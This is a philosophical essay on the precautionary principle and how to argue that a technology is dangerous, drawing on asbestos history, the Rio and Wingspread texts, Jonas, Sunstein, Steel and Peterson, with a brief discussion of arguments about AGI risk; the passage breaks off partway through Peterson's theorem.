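# The precautionary principle and unknown technological risk: what it takes to argue that a technology is dangerous

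## What does the precautionary principle say, and what kind of uncertainty is it for?

The precautionary principle is a family of principles in environmental law, risk regulation and philosophy. They share the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm does not excuse failing to act against it. A precautionary measure is any step taken against a harm before anyone has established that it will occur. It can be as mild as further study or as severe as a ban.

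The principle grew out of dissatisfaction with how governments had regulated hazards, and asbestos is the standard case. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the British record back to 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported lung injuries among asbestos workers and described the sharp, glass-like particles that a medical inspector had seen under the microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who had worked with asbestos for about fourteen years. The man told him that ten people had been working in the room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray reported the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because employers took more trouble over the dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Officials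 looked again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. The first health study of asbestos workers came only in 1930. It covered 363 people and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with twenty or more years in the job.

Waiting for proof works badly when a harm takes decades to appear, because the proof comes from people who have already been harmed. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes asbestos. By the time a study can show what a given level of dust does, factory owners have lowered the level and can say that today's exposure is probably safe. Nobody can test that claim for another 20 to 40 years, a gap that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna".

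Governments were also slow to ban asbestos once it was known to be dangerous, which is a different failure from ignoring the early warnings. Britain banned all asbestos only in 1999. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims, though the number comes from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands and deserves some caution. Most experts had accepted by 1964 that asbestos causes mesothelioma, so a ban in 1965 would have been an ordinary response to an established danger. The precautionary principle is meant for the earlier period, from 1898 to about 1930, when competent observers had grounds for suspicion and officials treated the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing.

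### From *Vorsorge* to Rio and Wingspread

West Germany gave the idea its first official form, as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. According to *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), the German term means much more than "foresight" and draws on a notion of good household management in which citizens, business and the state steer change together. In *Historische Entwicklung der Umweltbewertung von Chemikalien* (2020), Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, quotes the 1971 federal environment programme as saying that the state must not only react to damage but also use precaution and planning to keep damage from arising.

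Fifteen years later the Bundesregierung (1986), the West German federal government, worked this out in guidelines on pollutants, which distinguished three duties. Danger defence (*Gefahrenabwehr*) applies where experience or science makes harm sufficiently probable, and a remote possibility does not count. Precaution against risk (*Risikovorsorge*) starts earlier and extends to harms that officials cannot rule out only because science can neither confirm nor deny the causal link, a formula the government took from a 1985 ruling of the Federal Administrative Court. Care for the future (*Zukunftsvorsorge*) means designing products and processes to pollute less. The government wrote that gaps in knowledge must not lead to giving up precaution, and that nobody may dismiss a long-term risk merely because it cannot yet be quantified. It also required every measure to be proportionate, which included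 weighing its economic cost, and said that a return to pre-industrial conditions was neither possible nor desirable.

German proposals brought the idea to the international conferences on the North Sea, where ministers endorsed precautionary action in 1987. Five years later it became Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments negotiated. Steel notes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the UN climate convention contains a very similar statement. The other much-quoted wording comes from a meeting in January 1998, when an American advocacy group, the Science and Environmental Health Network, invited 32 scholars, scientists, activists and treaty negotiators to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, to define the principle. The participants spoke for themselves rather than for governments. The group's report,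 *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), contains their full statement.

| Clause | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | States, "according to their capabilities" | Governments, companies, communities, scientists, individuals |
| What harm counts | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | "Threats of harm to human health or the environment" |
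| State of the evidence | "Lack of full scientific certainty" | Some causal links "not fully established scientifically" |
| What follows | The lack of certainty is no reason to postpone measures | Precautionary measures "should be taken" |
| Limit on cost | Measures must be "cost-effective" | None, though decision-makers must examine all the alternatives, including no action |
| Burden of proof | No provision | On the proponent of the activity |
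| Procedure | No provision | Open, informed and democratic, with the affected parties included |

Principle 15 and the Wingspread statement differ mainly in what they require once there is a threat. Principle 15 only rules out incomplete scientific proof as an excuse for inaction. A government breaks it by leaving a pesticide on the market only because scientists have not finished proving the harm, but not by leaving it there because every remedy would cost too much. The Wingspread statement goes much further by making a threat of harm itself a reason to act, even if the harm would be neither serious nor irreversible and the measure is not cost-effective.

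They also moved the burden of proof. Whoever bears it must supply the evidence, and loses if the evidence falls short. Critics have taken this to mean that a company must prove its product absolutely safe, which no one could do. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls that a misconception, because the company has to show safety only up to some threshold. The misconception is understandable, since the statement contains no threshold and the organisers wrote in their own summary that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness.

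Under both texts, no one may demand full certainty before acting, but neither text sets a plausibility threshold. Such a threshold would be the least evidence of a feared harm needed for precaution to apply. Most of the later disputes about the principle go back to this omission.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of scientific certainty" can describe very different states of knowledge, which decision theorists name separately. Under risk, a person knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as with a bet on a fair die. Under uncertainty, the person knows the outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or only rough ones. Someone who lends money to a new neighbour knows that the neighbour will either repay it or not, but has no record from which to estimate the odds. Under ignorance, the person doesn't know all the possible outcomes. Someone who presses an unlabelled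 switch in a new house may expect a light or a fan, but may set off something they would never have thought of.

With a new technology, people are usually uncertain about the harms that somebody has already named and ignorant of the rest. Good probabilities mostly come from a track record, which a new technology does not have. Asbestos in 1898 is an example of both conditions. Deane had identified lung damage as a harm but had no reliable rate for it, and nobody had yet identified cancer as a harm. Reports linking asbestos to lung cancer date from the 1930s, and the study that tied it firmly to mesothelioma appeared in 1960. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency collection to which Gee and Greenberg contributed, concludes more generally that regulatory inaction has had costly consequences, some of which nobody could have foreseen.

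Real cases often fall between these categories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Steel, notes that regulators typically have a vague sense of how likely an outcome is. They know more than they would under strict uncertainty, but too little for the situation to count as risk. The "scientific uncertainty" in the official texts covers most cases of this kind.

The precautionary principle is best suited to cases where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. When both are known, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can weight each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Without probabilities, this calculation is impossible, and philosophers disagree about which decision rule should replace it. Ignorance, where the outcomes themselves are unknown, is harder still. The principle is much less useful there than people often suppose, because a harm that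 nobody can describe cannot count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and nobody can choose a measure to prevent it.

Governments can still act under ignorance, but in less targeted ways. In 1986 the German federal government reasoned that the dying forests of central Europe had exposed the limits of its forecasting, and that equally grave damage might be starting unnoticed in other ecosystems. It proposed permanent observation plots and a larger bank of stored environmental samples, so that later researchers could test for effects no one had yet thought to look for. A measure against a known harm can also reduce an unknown one. Gee and Greenberg argue that strict dust control against asbestosis would have reduced the toll of the cancers before anyone had discovered them. They are right, but only because the same dust happened to cause all of these diseases, and such a measure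 would not protect against an unknown harm with a different cause.

### What a version does, and what it has to specify

People who accept the precautionary principle may mean quite different kinds of rule by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts its versions by function.

Some guide action. The philosopher David Resnik's version, for example, tells decision-makers to take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious.

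Some versions of the precautionary principle are rules about what to believe, or at least about what regulators should assume. Toxicologists commonly take the dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to estimate an acceptable dose for humans. A bolder proposal is to give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. John Harris and Søren Holm object that discounting evidence in only one direction distorts our picture of the world. That is a serious objection to the bolder proposal, but not to dividing by 100, because a toxicologist can use that figure as a provisional margin of safety without believing that people are a hundred times more sensitive than the animals tested.

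A third group governs procedure. It includes the Wingspread demand for open and democratic decisions, and also Principle 15 if one reads it as a rule about which arguments are admissible. On that reading, the common complaint that Principle 15 doesn't specify what a minister should do is correct but irrelevant. Steel thinks the functions belong together and proposes a single principle meant to serve all of them.

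To apply any version of the precautionary principle to an actual technology, we need to specify how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what measure follows. Steel calls these the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the recommended precaution. He gives two example versions, which would produce very different economies. The first bans an activity if there is even a possibility that it will do irreversible harm. The second requires a substitute, if a feasible one exists, when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm.

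The Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle* describes measures ranging from gathering information to prohibiting a substance. The economist Alan Randall argues that the more we are likely to learn about the threat from a measure, the less evidence we should demand before taking it, so a call for monitoring needs less evidence than a call for a ban.

Suppose a company invents a roof coating made of microscopic glass flakes that keeps houses cool in summer. One laboratory has found scarring in the lungs of mice that breathed high doses of the flakes. Nobody has measured how much of the material comes off a roof, and no person is known to have fallen ill. Under the regulator's version of the precautionary principle, if there is some scientific evidence that a product can cause irreversible injury to people, the maker must keep it off homes and schools until someone has measured the exposure.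 The mouse study meets that condition, so the coating may be used on warehouses but not yet on homes or schools.

Now change one part at a time and leave the facts alone.

- **The harm.** Let the rule apply only to products that could kill thousands of people. Scarred lungs in mice are not evidence of that, and the coating goes on every roof.
- **The evidence.** Restore the original harm, but require an observed effect in humans. The coating again goes on every roof, and if the scarring takes decades to appear, so will the evidence.
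- **The measure.** Restore the original evidence, but prescribe a ban. The coating now comes off the warehouses as well. Prescribe an exposure study with sales continuing, and it stays on sale for everyone.

The evidence condition can instead be weakened to require only a possibility of injury. The coating then stays off homes, as it did at first, but so does the ordinary paint it was meant to replace, because nobody can rule out every possible injury from paint either. Under this condition, the mouse study no longer affects the verdict.

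## How does being cautious about new technology differ from arguing that one is dangerous?

Two neighbours object to a glass-flake roof coating. Ruth says that it is new, that nobody knows what it will do, and that residents should wait. She said the same about heat pumps and induction hobs. Carla does not object to heat pumps. She says that the flakes scarred the lungs of mice, that weather may loosen them from the roof, and that people below would then breathe in particles that ordinary paint does not contain.

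Ruth is generally inclined to go slowly with new technologies, whereas Carla argues that this coating is dangerous. Carla names a harm, a way the coating would cause it, and a feature that the coating has and its rivals lack. Anyone could test her claim by hanging an air sampler under the eaves. If no flakes turned up, she would have to find another way the coating could cause the harm or drop the objection. Ruth objects to the coating because it is new, so only time would satisfy her.

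Ruth may still be the wiser neighbour. A cautious disposition can be a sensible policy toward new technology, and some philosophers have defended one. People go wrong when they move from that disposition to a claim about one technology without noticing, usually by saying "we don't know that it's safe". That is true of every new technology, so it can't be a reason to stop this one and allow the others.

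### Jonas and Sandin on being cautious

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts about a technology conflict, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, traces this rule to the idea that modern technology has effects beyond what anyone can foresee and now puts humanity itself at stake. Jonas took it as an axiom that no one may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole, so a hopeful forecast that might be wrong doesn't justify taking that risk.

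Jonas thought that people had to learn to fear for future generations. People readily fear nuclear war, because everyone fears a violent death, but they don't feel the same fear for descendants whose fate they will not share. Jonas therefore made it a duty to imagine the calamities that might befall those descendants, and a further duty to let oneself be moved by them. He called this the "heuristics of fear", because he believed that people discover what they value by noticing what they recoil from. For example, someone with no theory of human dignity may still recoil from the idea of children engineered for spare organs, and learn something about their own values from that reaction.

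This is a good argument about values but a poor one about facts, because recoiling from a scenario shows that it would be terrible, not that a given technology is likely to bring it about. Jonas partly saw this, since he wrote that his imagined cases should serve as illustrations, not proofs. But his practical rule ignores the distinction. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, reads the rule as requiring only that a worst case be possible, whatever its probability. Guillaume sees a real difference here between Jonas and the precautionary principle. Under the principle, officials adjust provisional measures as science advances, whereas Jonas held that the uncertainty would never be resolved.

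Jonas's position differs somewhat from Ruth's, since an induction hob does not threaten humanity. But one can imagine how most powerful technologies could lead to human extinction, and his rule does not distinguish between them.

Jonas defended alarmists whose disasters fail to arrive. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his argument that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and he thought it unjust to mock the prophet afterwards. This is fair if people acted on the warning. But if they ignored it and nothing happened, that counts at least somewhat against the prophet, because a defence that covered both cases would leave no way to tell good prophets from bad ones.

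The philosopher Per Sandin proposes a milder principle that treats caution as a virtue, like courage or honesty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2009 version requires us to do all and only what "a cautious agent would perform in the circumstances". Sandin argues that people can often agree on what such an agent would do, because they have seen regulation fail before and can extrapolate. He also thinks the principle avoids extremism, since a truly cautious agent would be unlikely to choose a policy that does more harm than good in the long run.

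The encyclopedia objects that Sandin never specifies "the circumstances", and the roof coating shows how much depends on them. If a cautious agent knows only that the product is new, she might ask a few questions. If she knows about the mouse study, she might keep the coating off schools. If she also knows that months of air sampling found nothing, she might put it on her own roof. Her character is the same in each case, but her decision changes with the facts, and an argued claim supplies those facts. So the principle is incomplete, though a person with Carla's evidence could use it well.

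Five years earlier, *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution* (Sandin, 2004) had set a stricter test for what counts as a precaution. Sandin argued that people always take precautions against some particular undesirable thing. The agent must intend to prevent that thing and must not think it certain or highly probable if she does nothing. She must also have good reasons, by some external standard, for believing that it might happen and that her action would help. A guest who brings a fire extinguisher to a fancy-dress party as part of his costume has not taken a precaution, even if he later puts out a fire with it. A factory worker who dances at the gates each morning to appease the spirits in a hazardous chemical has not taken one either, because he means to protect himself but has no good reason to think that dancing works.

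Ruth doesn't quite fit this definition, because the only harm she can say she wants to prevent is "whatever it turns out to do". That may be enough to justify monitoring, as with the West German observation plots, but the only safeguard it lets her choose is doing without the product.

### The opposite disposition

In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More argues for a general readiness to go ahead with new technology. More, a transhumanist who wants to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, drafted the principle as a result of a summit the Extropy Institute held in 2004. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and concludes that the burden of proof belongs to whoever wants to restrict it. The expanded 2005 version lists ten component principles, though it gives the number as nine. Under these principles, decision-makers should, among other things, deal with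 proven threats before hypothetical ones, judge technological risks on the same basis as natural risks, count the benefits lost by giving up a technology, and set a date for revisiting each decision.

More argues that a widely applied precautionary principle would have stopped chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. This argument works against the strictest wording he considers, which would permit no new technology without scientific proof that it is harmless. He gives no source for that wording. The argument fails against Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which requires measures to be cost-effective. Refusing to chlorinate a city's drinking water would not meet that requirement, because it would leave the water full of pathogens.

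His better argument is that people learn by acting. *What Does It Mean to Have a Conversation about a New Technology*, a 2013 blog post, makes the same argument, drawing on *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which Aaron Wildavsky warned against a mentality of "trial without error". Nobody could have predicted everything that would go wrong with electricity, and a society that waits for a complete account of a technology's risks before using it will never get one.

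But trial and error works only if errors show up soon and people survive them. More's principle would have protected asbestos workers poorly, because it allows restrictions only where an impact has "both significant probability and severity", and it ranks immediate threats above distant ones. In 1898 the factory inspectors had no estimate of the probability of harm, and much of the harm was decades away.

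However, More accepts proportionate restrictions once somebody shows that a harm is probable and severe, and he gives extra weight to irreversible effects. He is therefore open to arguments that a technology is dangerous, but he holds them to a high standard.

### What an indiscriminate warning is worth

If someone has the same reaction to every new technology, other people can't learn anything from that reaction. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. One form of it is:

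odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a person's warning is the chance that they would warn about a technology if it were dangerous, divided by the chance that they would warn about it if it were safe. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of new technologies are seriously dangerous, so the odds before any warning are 1 to 99. Ruth warns about 90% of the dangerous technologies and 90% of the safe ones, so her ratio is 1 and her warning leaves the odds unchanged. Carla warns about 90% of the dangerous ones but only 10% of the safe ones, so her ratio is 9 and her warning raises the odds to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

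The table shows counts for 1,000 hypothetical new technologies, 10 of which are dangerous. It also adds Dev, an enthusiast who warns about 1 in 10 dangerous technologies and 1 in 100 safe ones.

| Who warns | Dangerous technologies warned about (of 10) | Safe technologies warned about (of 990) | Chance that a technology they warn about is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 891 | 1% |
| Carla | 9 | 99 | About 8% |
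| Dev | 1 | About 10 | About 9% |

Ruth was right about nine of the ten dangerous technologies, but she also gave 891 warnings about technologies that weren't dangerous, so her record is less impressive than it sounds. Similarly, if someone calls nearly everything safe, we learn nothing when they call a particular technology safe.

The calculation covers only the fact that somebody has warned. If Ruth reads the mouse study aloud at a street meeting, the study has its own likelihood ratio, and her history of false alarms doesn't weaken it. Few real critics of technology have issued enough warnings for anyone to work out their ratio, so in most cases we have to judge the argument. Even a warning from Carla is a false alarm eleven times out of twelve, so it is a reason to look harder at the technology and perhaps to take some measures, but it doesn't establish the danger.

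### Making an exception to a good record

Dev misses nine dangers in ten, so his silence is almost no evidence that a technology is safe. His rare warnings are slightly stronger evidence of danger than Carla's. This is one reason people listen when someone who generally likes technology objects to a particular one, and it makes the objector's explanation of the exception worth examining.

Gregory Kaebnick and his co-authors argued in *Science* in 2016 that precaution about gene drives is consistent with support for science. A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance allows, so it can spread through a wild population. A media advisory from the Hastings Center, the bioethics institute where Kaebnick works, describes the promise as eradicating mosquito-borne diseases and conserving endangered species, and the danger as harm to entire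 ecosystems. Both come from the ability to spread, which an ordinary laboratory modification doesn't have. The article did not call for a halt, and the advisory's headline, "'Off Ramps Rather than Barricades' in Governance of Emerging Technologies," suggests letting work proceed while keeping ways to stop it.

In his post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, Rob Bensinger makes a much bigger exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the automation of every human cognitive ability. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, wasn't dangerous, but he argues that this is evidence about AGI only insofar as the two are alike in the ways that matter. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes a common belief that technology has done too much good for any single invention to outweigh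 it. Yudkowsky asks who is supposed to be guaranteeing that this continues, though he doesn't dispute the good technology has done so far.

They are right that nobody is, but this only takes away a reassurance. Bensinger calls AGI "a very new sort of beast", but Ruth could say the same of the induction hob. His more specific claim is that AGI systems would develop advanced nanotechnology within a few months to a few years of matching human scientists and engineers. AlphaGo lacked that capability, which could plausibly do great damage. This claim is the part of his case that separates AGI from other software, and it needs its own evidence.

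### Conservative forecasts and conservative decisions

The same post separates two meanings of "conservative" that people often confuse. A conservative prediction is that a new technology will change little, while a conservative decision doesn't depend heavily on that prediction being right. Bensinger takes the distinction from an example Yudkowsky gave in 2001. When a company plans a toll bridge, the conservative assumption for revenue is that half as many drivers will come as expected, but the conservative assumption for engineering is that ten times as many will come, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. If the engineers designed the bridge for the low revenue forecast, it could collapse and kill people.

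Sandin makes a related point with the example of Harry and Sally, who both have private aeroplanes and agree that a crash is extremely unlikely and wouldn't be very severe. Sally buys a parachute and Harry doesn't. She is taking a precaution, but she is no more pessimistic than he is, because pessimism concerns what people believe rather than what they do.

The encyclopedia traces to Jonas the idea of giving more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. Harris and Holm criticised this idea for distorting our picture of the world. Their criticism is sound if Jonas's rule is about what to believe. The rule is much easier to defend if it is about what to do, because a person can forecast as accurately as possible and still refuse to take the risk.

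Making a conservative decision still requires some idea of how bad things could get. Engineers design bridges for ten times the expected traffic because they know roughly how heavy traffic can get. One reader of Bensinger's post complained that preparing for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will multiply its own traffic a million times. Bensinger replied that he was addressing people who already put the chance nearer to one in ten but act as if it were negligible, and that he wasn't asking anyone to hedge against one-in-a-thousand risks. That is a fair reply to those people, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the scenario is far-fetched. For that, he would have to argue for the scenario itself.

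### What each kind of caution can justify

The evidence needed to justify a measure depends on how much the measure sacrifices. In an example with the same 1% figure, a dangerous technology would do 3,000 units of damage. A safeguard would halve the damage at a loss of 5 units. A ban would prevent all of it but give up 100 units of benefits.

With no warning, or with a warning from Ruth, the expected damage is 30. The safeguard is worth having because it prevents 15 of that damage and costs 5, but the ban is not, since it would prevent all 30 at a cost of 100. After a warning from Carla, the expected damage is 250. The net gain is then 120 from the safeguard and 150 from the ban, so the ban is the better choice. On these numbers, general caution is enough to justify the safeguard for every new technology, but a ban requires a reason to single one out.

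If the damage is 20,000 instead, the ban is narrowly the better choice even at a 1% probability. Jonas's position depends on stakes of this kind, since a large enough loss can outweigh almost any benefit at almost any probability. But somebody still has to show that a given technology is one of the few that could do so much damage, and the fact that it is new doesn't show that.

The least demanding precaution is to ask about a new technology's possible drawbacks. Wolff (2014) observes in *The Precautionary Attitude* that people associated with a new development are quick to point out its benefits and slower to mention its possible drawbacks. Anyone can ask about those drawbacks without a theory of what will go wrong, so this much caution is reasonable toward every new technology.

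Power lines are an example of the next step up. In the 1980s some researchers suspected that the magnetic fields around the lines might affect health, but nobody knew whether there was a risk or how large it was. In 1989 Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a policy called prudent avoidance. A report for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described it as looking systematically for ways to keep people out of the fields, and using only those that seemed prudent investments given their cost and the state of the science. Utility commissions in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Hawaii adopted some form of it. Colorado's rule suggests routing lines away from schools and hospitals, building taller towers, widening the corridors, rearranging the conductors, or burying the line.

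Prudent avoidance requires a suspected cause and a way to reduce exposure to it, which is more than Ruth could supply but much less than Carla would need to get a product banned. Part of its appeal is that acting before there is firm evidence can be far less expensive. Moving a power line away from a school costs little while the route is still being planned and a great deal once the towers are up.

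A ban on power lines would have eliminated their electromagnetic fields, but also refrigeration, street lighting and most of what keeps a hospital running. To justify the ban, its supporters would have had to show that the fields do more harm than losing electricity would, and a suspicion about a risk of unknown size is far from enough to show that.

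## Does the principle defeat itself when every option carries risk?

A ban on power lines would have replaced a suspected danger with several certain ones. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) treats this as the normal case, because every precaution carries risks of its own, and so does taking no precaution. A principle that required people to avoid all risks would therefore rule out every option.

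He aims this argument at a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires officials to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. The risk needs only a little scientific plausibility.

On this argument, the strong version leaves a regulator no permitted option for the glass-flake roof coating. It forbids putting the coating on homes because the mouse study suggests a risk to people's lungs. But the coating keeps houses cool in summer, and heat waves kill people, so keeping it off homes also creates a possible health risk and is forbidden too. Coating half the homes is forbidden as well, since some residents would breathe the flakes and others would overheat.

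Sunstein mentions other ways regulation can do harm. People may switch from a restricted product to a more dangerous one, and very high spending is associated with worse health.

He accepts weak versions such as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which only stop people from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. He calls them truisms, but useful ones, because some people do demand certainty. In a survey published in 1998, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

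### Why the strong version seems to give guidance

Many people think the strong version can guide their decisions, which is odd if it forbids everything. Sunstein argues that they think so because they notice only some of the risks, and he draws on psychology to identify the ones they miss.

People dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. A resident whose lungs were scarred by the flakes would lose health she has now, whereas a cooler bedroom would be a gain. She therefore worries about the flakes and gives little thought to the heat, which she is used to.

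People also tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference, which favors summer heat over manufactured glass flakes. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, repeats Sunstein's counterexample of tobacco, a natural product that kills its users. Sunstein adds that people fear whatever comes easily to mind, which is why air travel gets far more public attention than heat waves.

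Sunstein argues that precaution is selective in practice, citing a finding that Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease. The pattern fits his explanation, but differences in evidence or values could also produce it. And even if the resident overlooks the heat for a bad reason, she may still be right about the coating, for example if her town has mild summers and the heat poses little risk.

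### Manson's imagined catastrophes

Sunstein's argument depends on the actual side effects of regulation. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson attacked a version of the precautionary principle that fails even without them. This version, which he called the catastrophe principle, requires a remedy whenever an activity might cause a catastrophe, however little evidence there is.

Manson compared this to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The standard reply is that a god might instead reward doubters and punish believers, in which case the same reasoning supports doubt.

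Precaution against a bare possibility has the same problem. If we must stop burning fossil fuels because it might possibly end human life, then we must also keep burning them, because stopping might possibly ruin the world economy and start a nuclear war that ends human life. A student essay, *Final paper for PHIL321*, quotes Manson's conclusion that a catastrophic effect can't rationally compel us to adopt a remedy unless we know that the remedy won't be catastrophic too. But if the principle included that condition, it would never recommend a remedy, because nobody can rule out every imaginable catastrophe.

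Anyone who replies that the two stories aren't equally believable may well be right, but is now comparing evidence rather than relying on mere possibility. Manson's objection therefore defeats only the versions of the principle that require no evidence. It doesn't defeat Carla's case against the coating, because an opponent would need evidence as good as the mouse study to counter it.

### Steel's answer

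Critics often combine these complaints into what Steel calls the dilemma objection, which holds that weak versions of the principle are true but trivial, while strong versions are incoherent because they recommend against the measures they require.

Steel rejects several earlier replies. Some defenders proposed considering only harms that meet a threshold of plausibility. This rules out imaginary wars, but there can be good evidence for a precaution's side effects too. Sandin suggested that we judge a precaution only in relation to the danger at hand. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the risk of breeding resistant bacteria is a separate question. Steel replies that a hospital deciding on its prescribing rules has no good reason to ignore resistance, and he is surely right. Others argued that it is worse to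 cause harm than to fail to prevent it. But issuing a regulation is an action, so the government causes any harm that results from it.

Steel's own account has three parts. The most basic, which he calls the meta-precautionary principle, is that when something seriously threatens the environment, officials should not treat their uncertainty about it as grounds for doing nothing. This rules out any method of choosing policies that would leave officials stuck until the science was settled, but it doesn't determine which policy they should choose. For example, officials couldn't use it alone to decide whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water.

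The second part consists of the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the recommended precaution, which the roof coating example illustrated earlier. Steel calls these three the "tripod" and lets people adjust each one to the case.

The third part is proportionality, the idea that a more severe and more plausible threat justifies a more aggressive measure. Steel makes this more exact with two tests:

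- Consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a measure must not also recommend against that measure.
- Efficiency: among the measures that pass the first test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

One version of the principle that Steel favours requires phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Suppose a government fears that a hostile state's weapons programme could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and proposes to invade. War can also kill that many, by mechanisms familiar from earlier wars. The version that justifies stopping the weapons programme therefore also rules out the invasion, so the invasion fails the consistency test. Steel suggests that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 may be such a case. The weapons may still be dangerous, and the government could still propose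 inspections, which carry no comparable danger.

A carbon tax passes the consistency test. Greenhouse gas emissions could severely harm many millions of people by a plausible mechanism, so this version of the principle calls for restricting them. Steel cites estimates that an effective tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5% by 2050, but he sees little basis for calling that a catastrophe, so the same version does not recommend against the tax. Efficiency then favours the cheapest measure that still counts as a significant restriction, which excludes a token tax of a cent a tonne. Shutting every coal, oil and gas plant tomorrow would fail the consistency test, because suddenly losing that much power and transport could cause mass starvation.

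Steel has a good answer to Sunstein. He counts the side effects of a precaution, but they rule it out only if they are as serious and as well supported by evidence as the version of the principle being applied requires. Most precautions carry some risk, as Sunstein argues, but far fewer carry a plausible risk of catastrophe.

### What the reviewers doubted

The ethicist Christian Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, called Steel's book the best general philosophical treatment of precaution to date, but noted that the two tests apply to measures and can't be used to choose between versions of the principle. In a town with mild summers, one regulator might restrict the coating because of a mouse study, while another would wait for an injured person. The restriction would pass both tests, but this wouldn't show that a mouse study is enough evidence. Munthe argues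 that settling such questions requires an ethics of risk, which Steel tries to do without.

Steel claims that requiring consistency rules out versions of the precautionary principle that ban every option. Munthe disagrees. Such a version could never justify a measure, but he thinks this shows only that it is useless in practice, not that it is wrong.

The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem thought that Steel had escaped the dilemma but had applied his principle too broadly. Steel defends precaution by pointing to past delays in dealing with environmental hazards. According to Boyer-Kassem's 2019 *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, this record supports a principle for public policy on health and the environment, where the harm is catastrophic and the mechanism plausible. Steel also applies his principle to war and even to one person's decision to ride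 a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer-Kassem adds that nobody can use the account as a ready-made decision rule, because people still have to make value judgements to fill in the conditions.

Steel's rejection of cost-benefit analysis as the sole basis for policy is more contentious. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein 2005) proposes balancing costs against benefits as the principled alternative to precaution. Steel objects that this method approves a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, so a lack of numbers becomes a reason to wait. Munthe finds Steel's case convincing, and it is convincing against an agency that puts off every decision until it has precise figures. But an agency that makes rough estimates and decides on time is also doing cost-benefit analysis, and the meta-principle gives no reason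 to object to it.

Critics have also complained that Steel's approach can count the same danger twice. He wants concern for health to influence how much evidence scientists demand before they report a hazard, and he wants regulators to apply a precautionary rule to their reports. If a laboratory lowers its standard of proof because scarred lungs would be terrible, and the regulator then restricts the coating on weak evidence for the same reason, the margin of safety may be much larger than either intended. Steel could avoid this by having the laboratory state how it set its standard, so the regulator could allow for it.

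Another weak point is Steel's complaint that analysts who study the side effects of regulation are biased because they look only for harmful ones. Even if this is true, they could count the beneficial ones too. Steel also needs this work, since no one can apply his consistency test without knowing what effects a precaution might have.

### Peterson's theorem

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson put the charge of incoherence in mathematical form, arguing that the precautionary principle, as a rule for choosing between actions, conflicts with other rules that reasonable people accept. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) examines the stronger of his two theorems.

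Peterson separates "fatal" outcomes, meaning those bad enough to call for precaution, from the rest. The decision-maker can judge likelihoods only roughly. The theorem shows that four requirements can't all hold:

- Precaution: where two actions could each lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, and neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, prefer the action that is sufficiently less likely to lead to it.
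- Trade-offs: when a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the change. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
- Dominance: do not prefer one action to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
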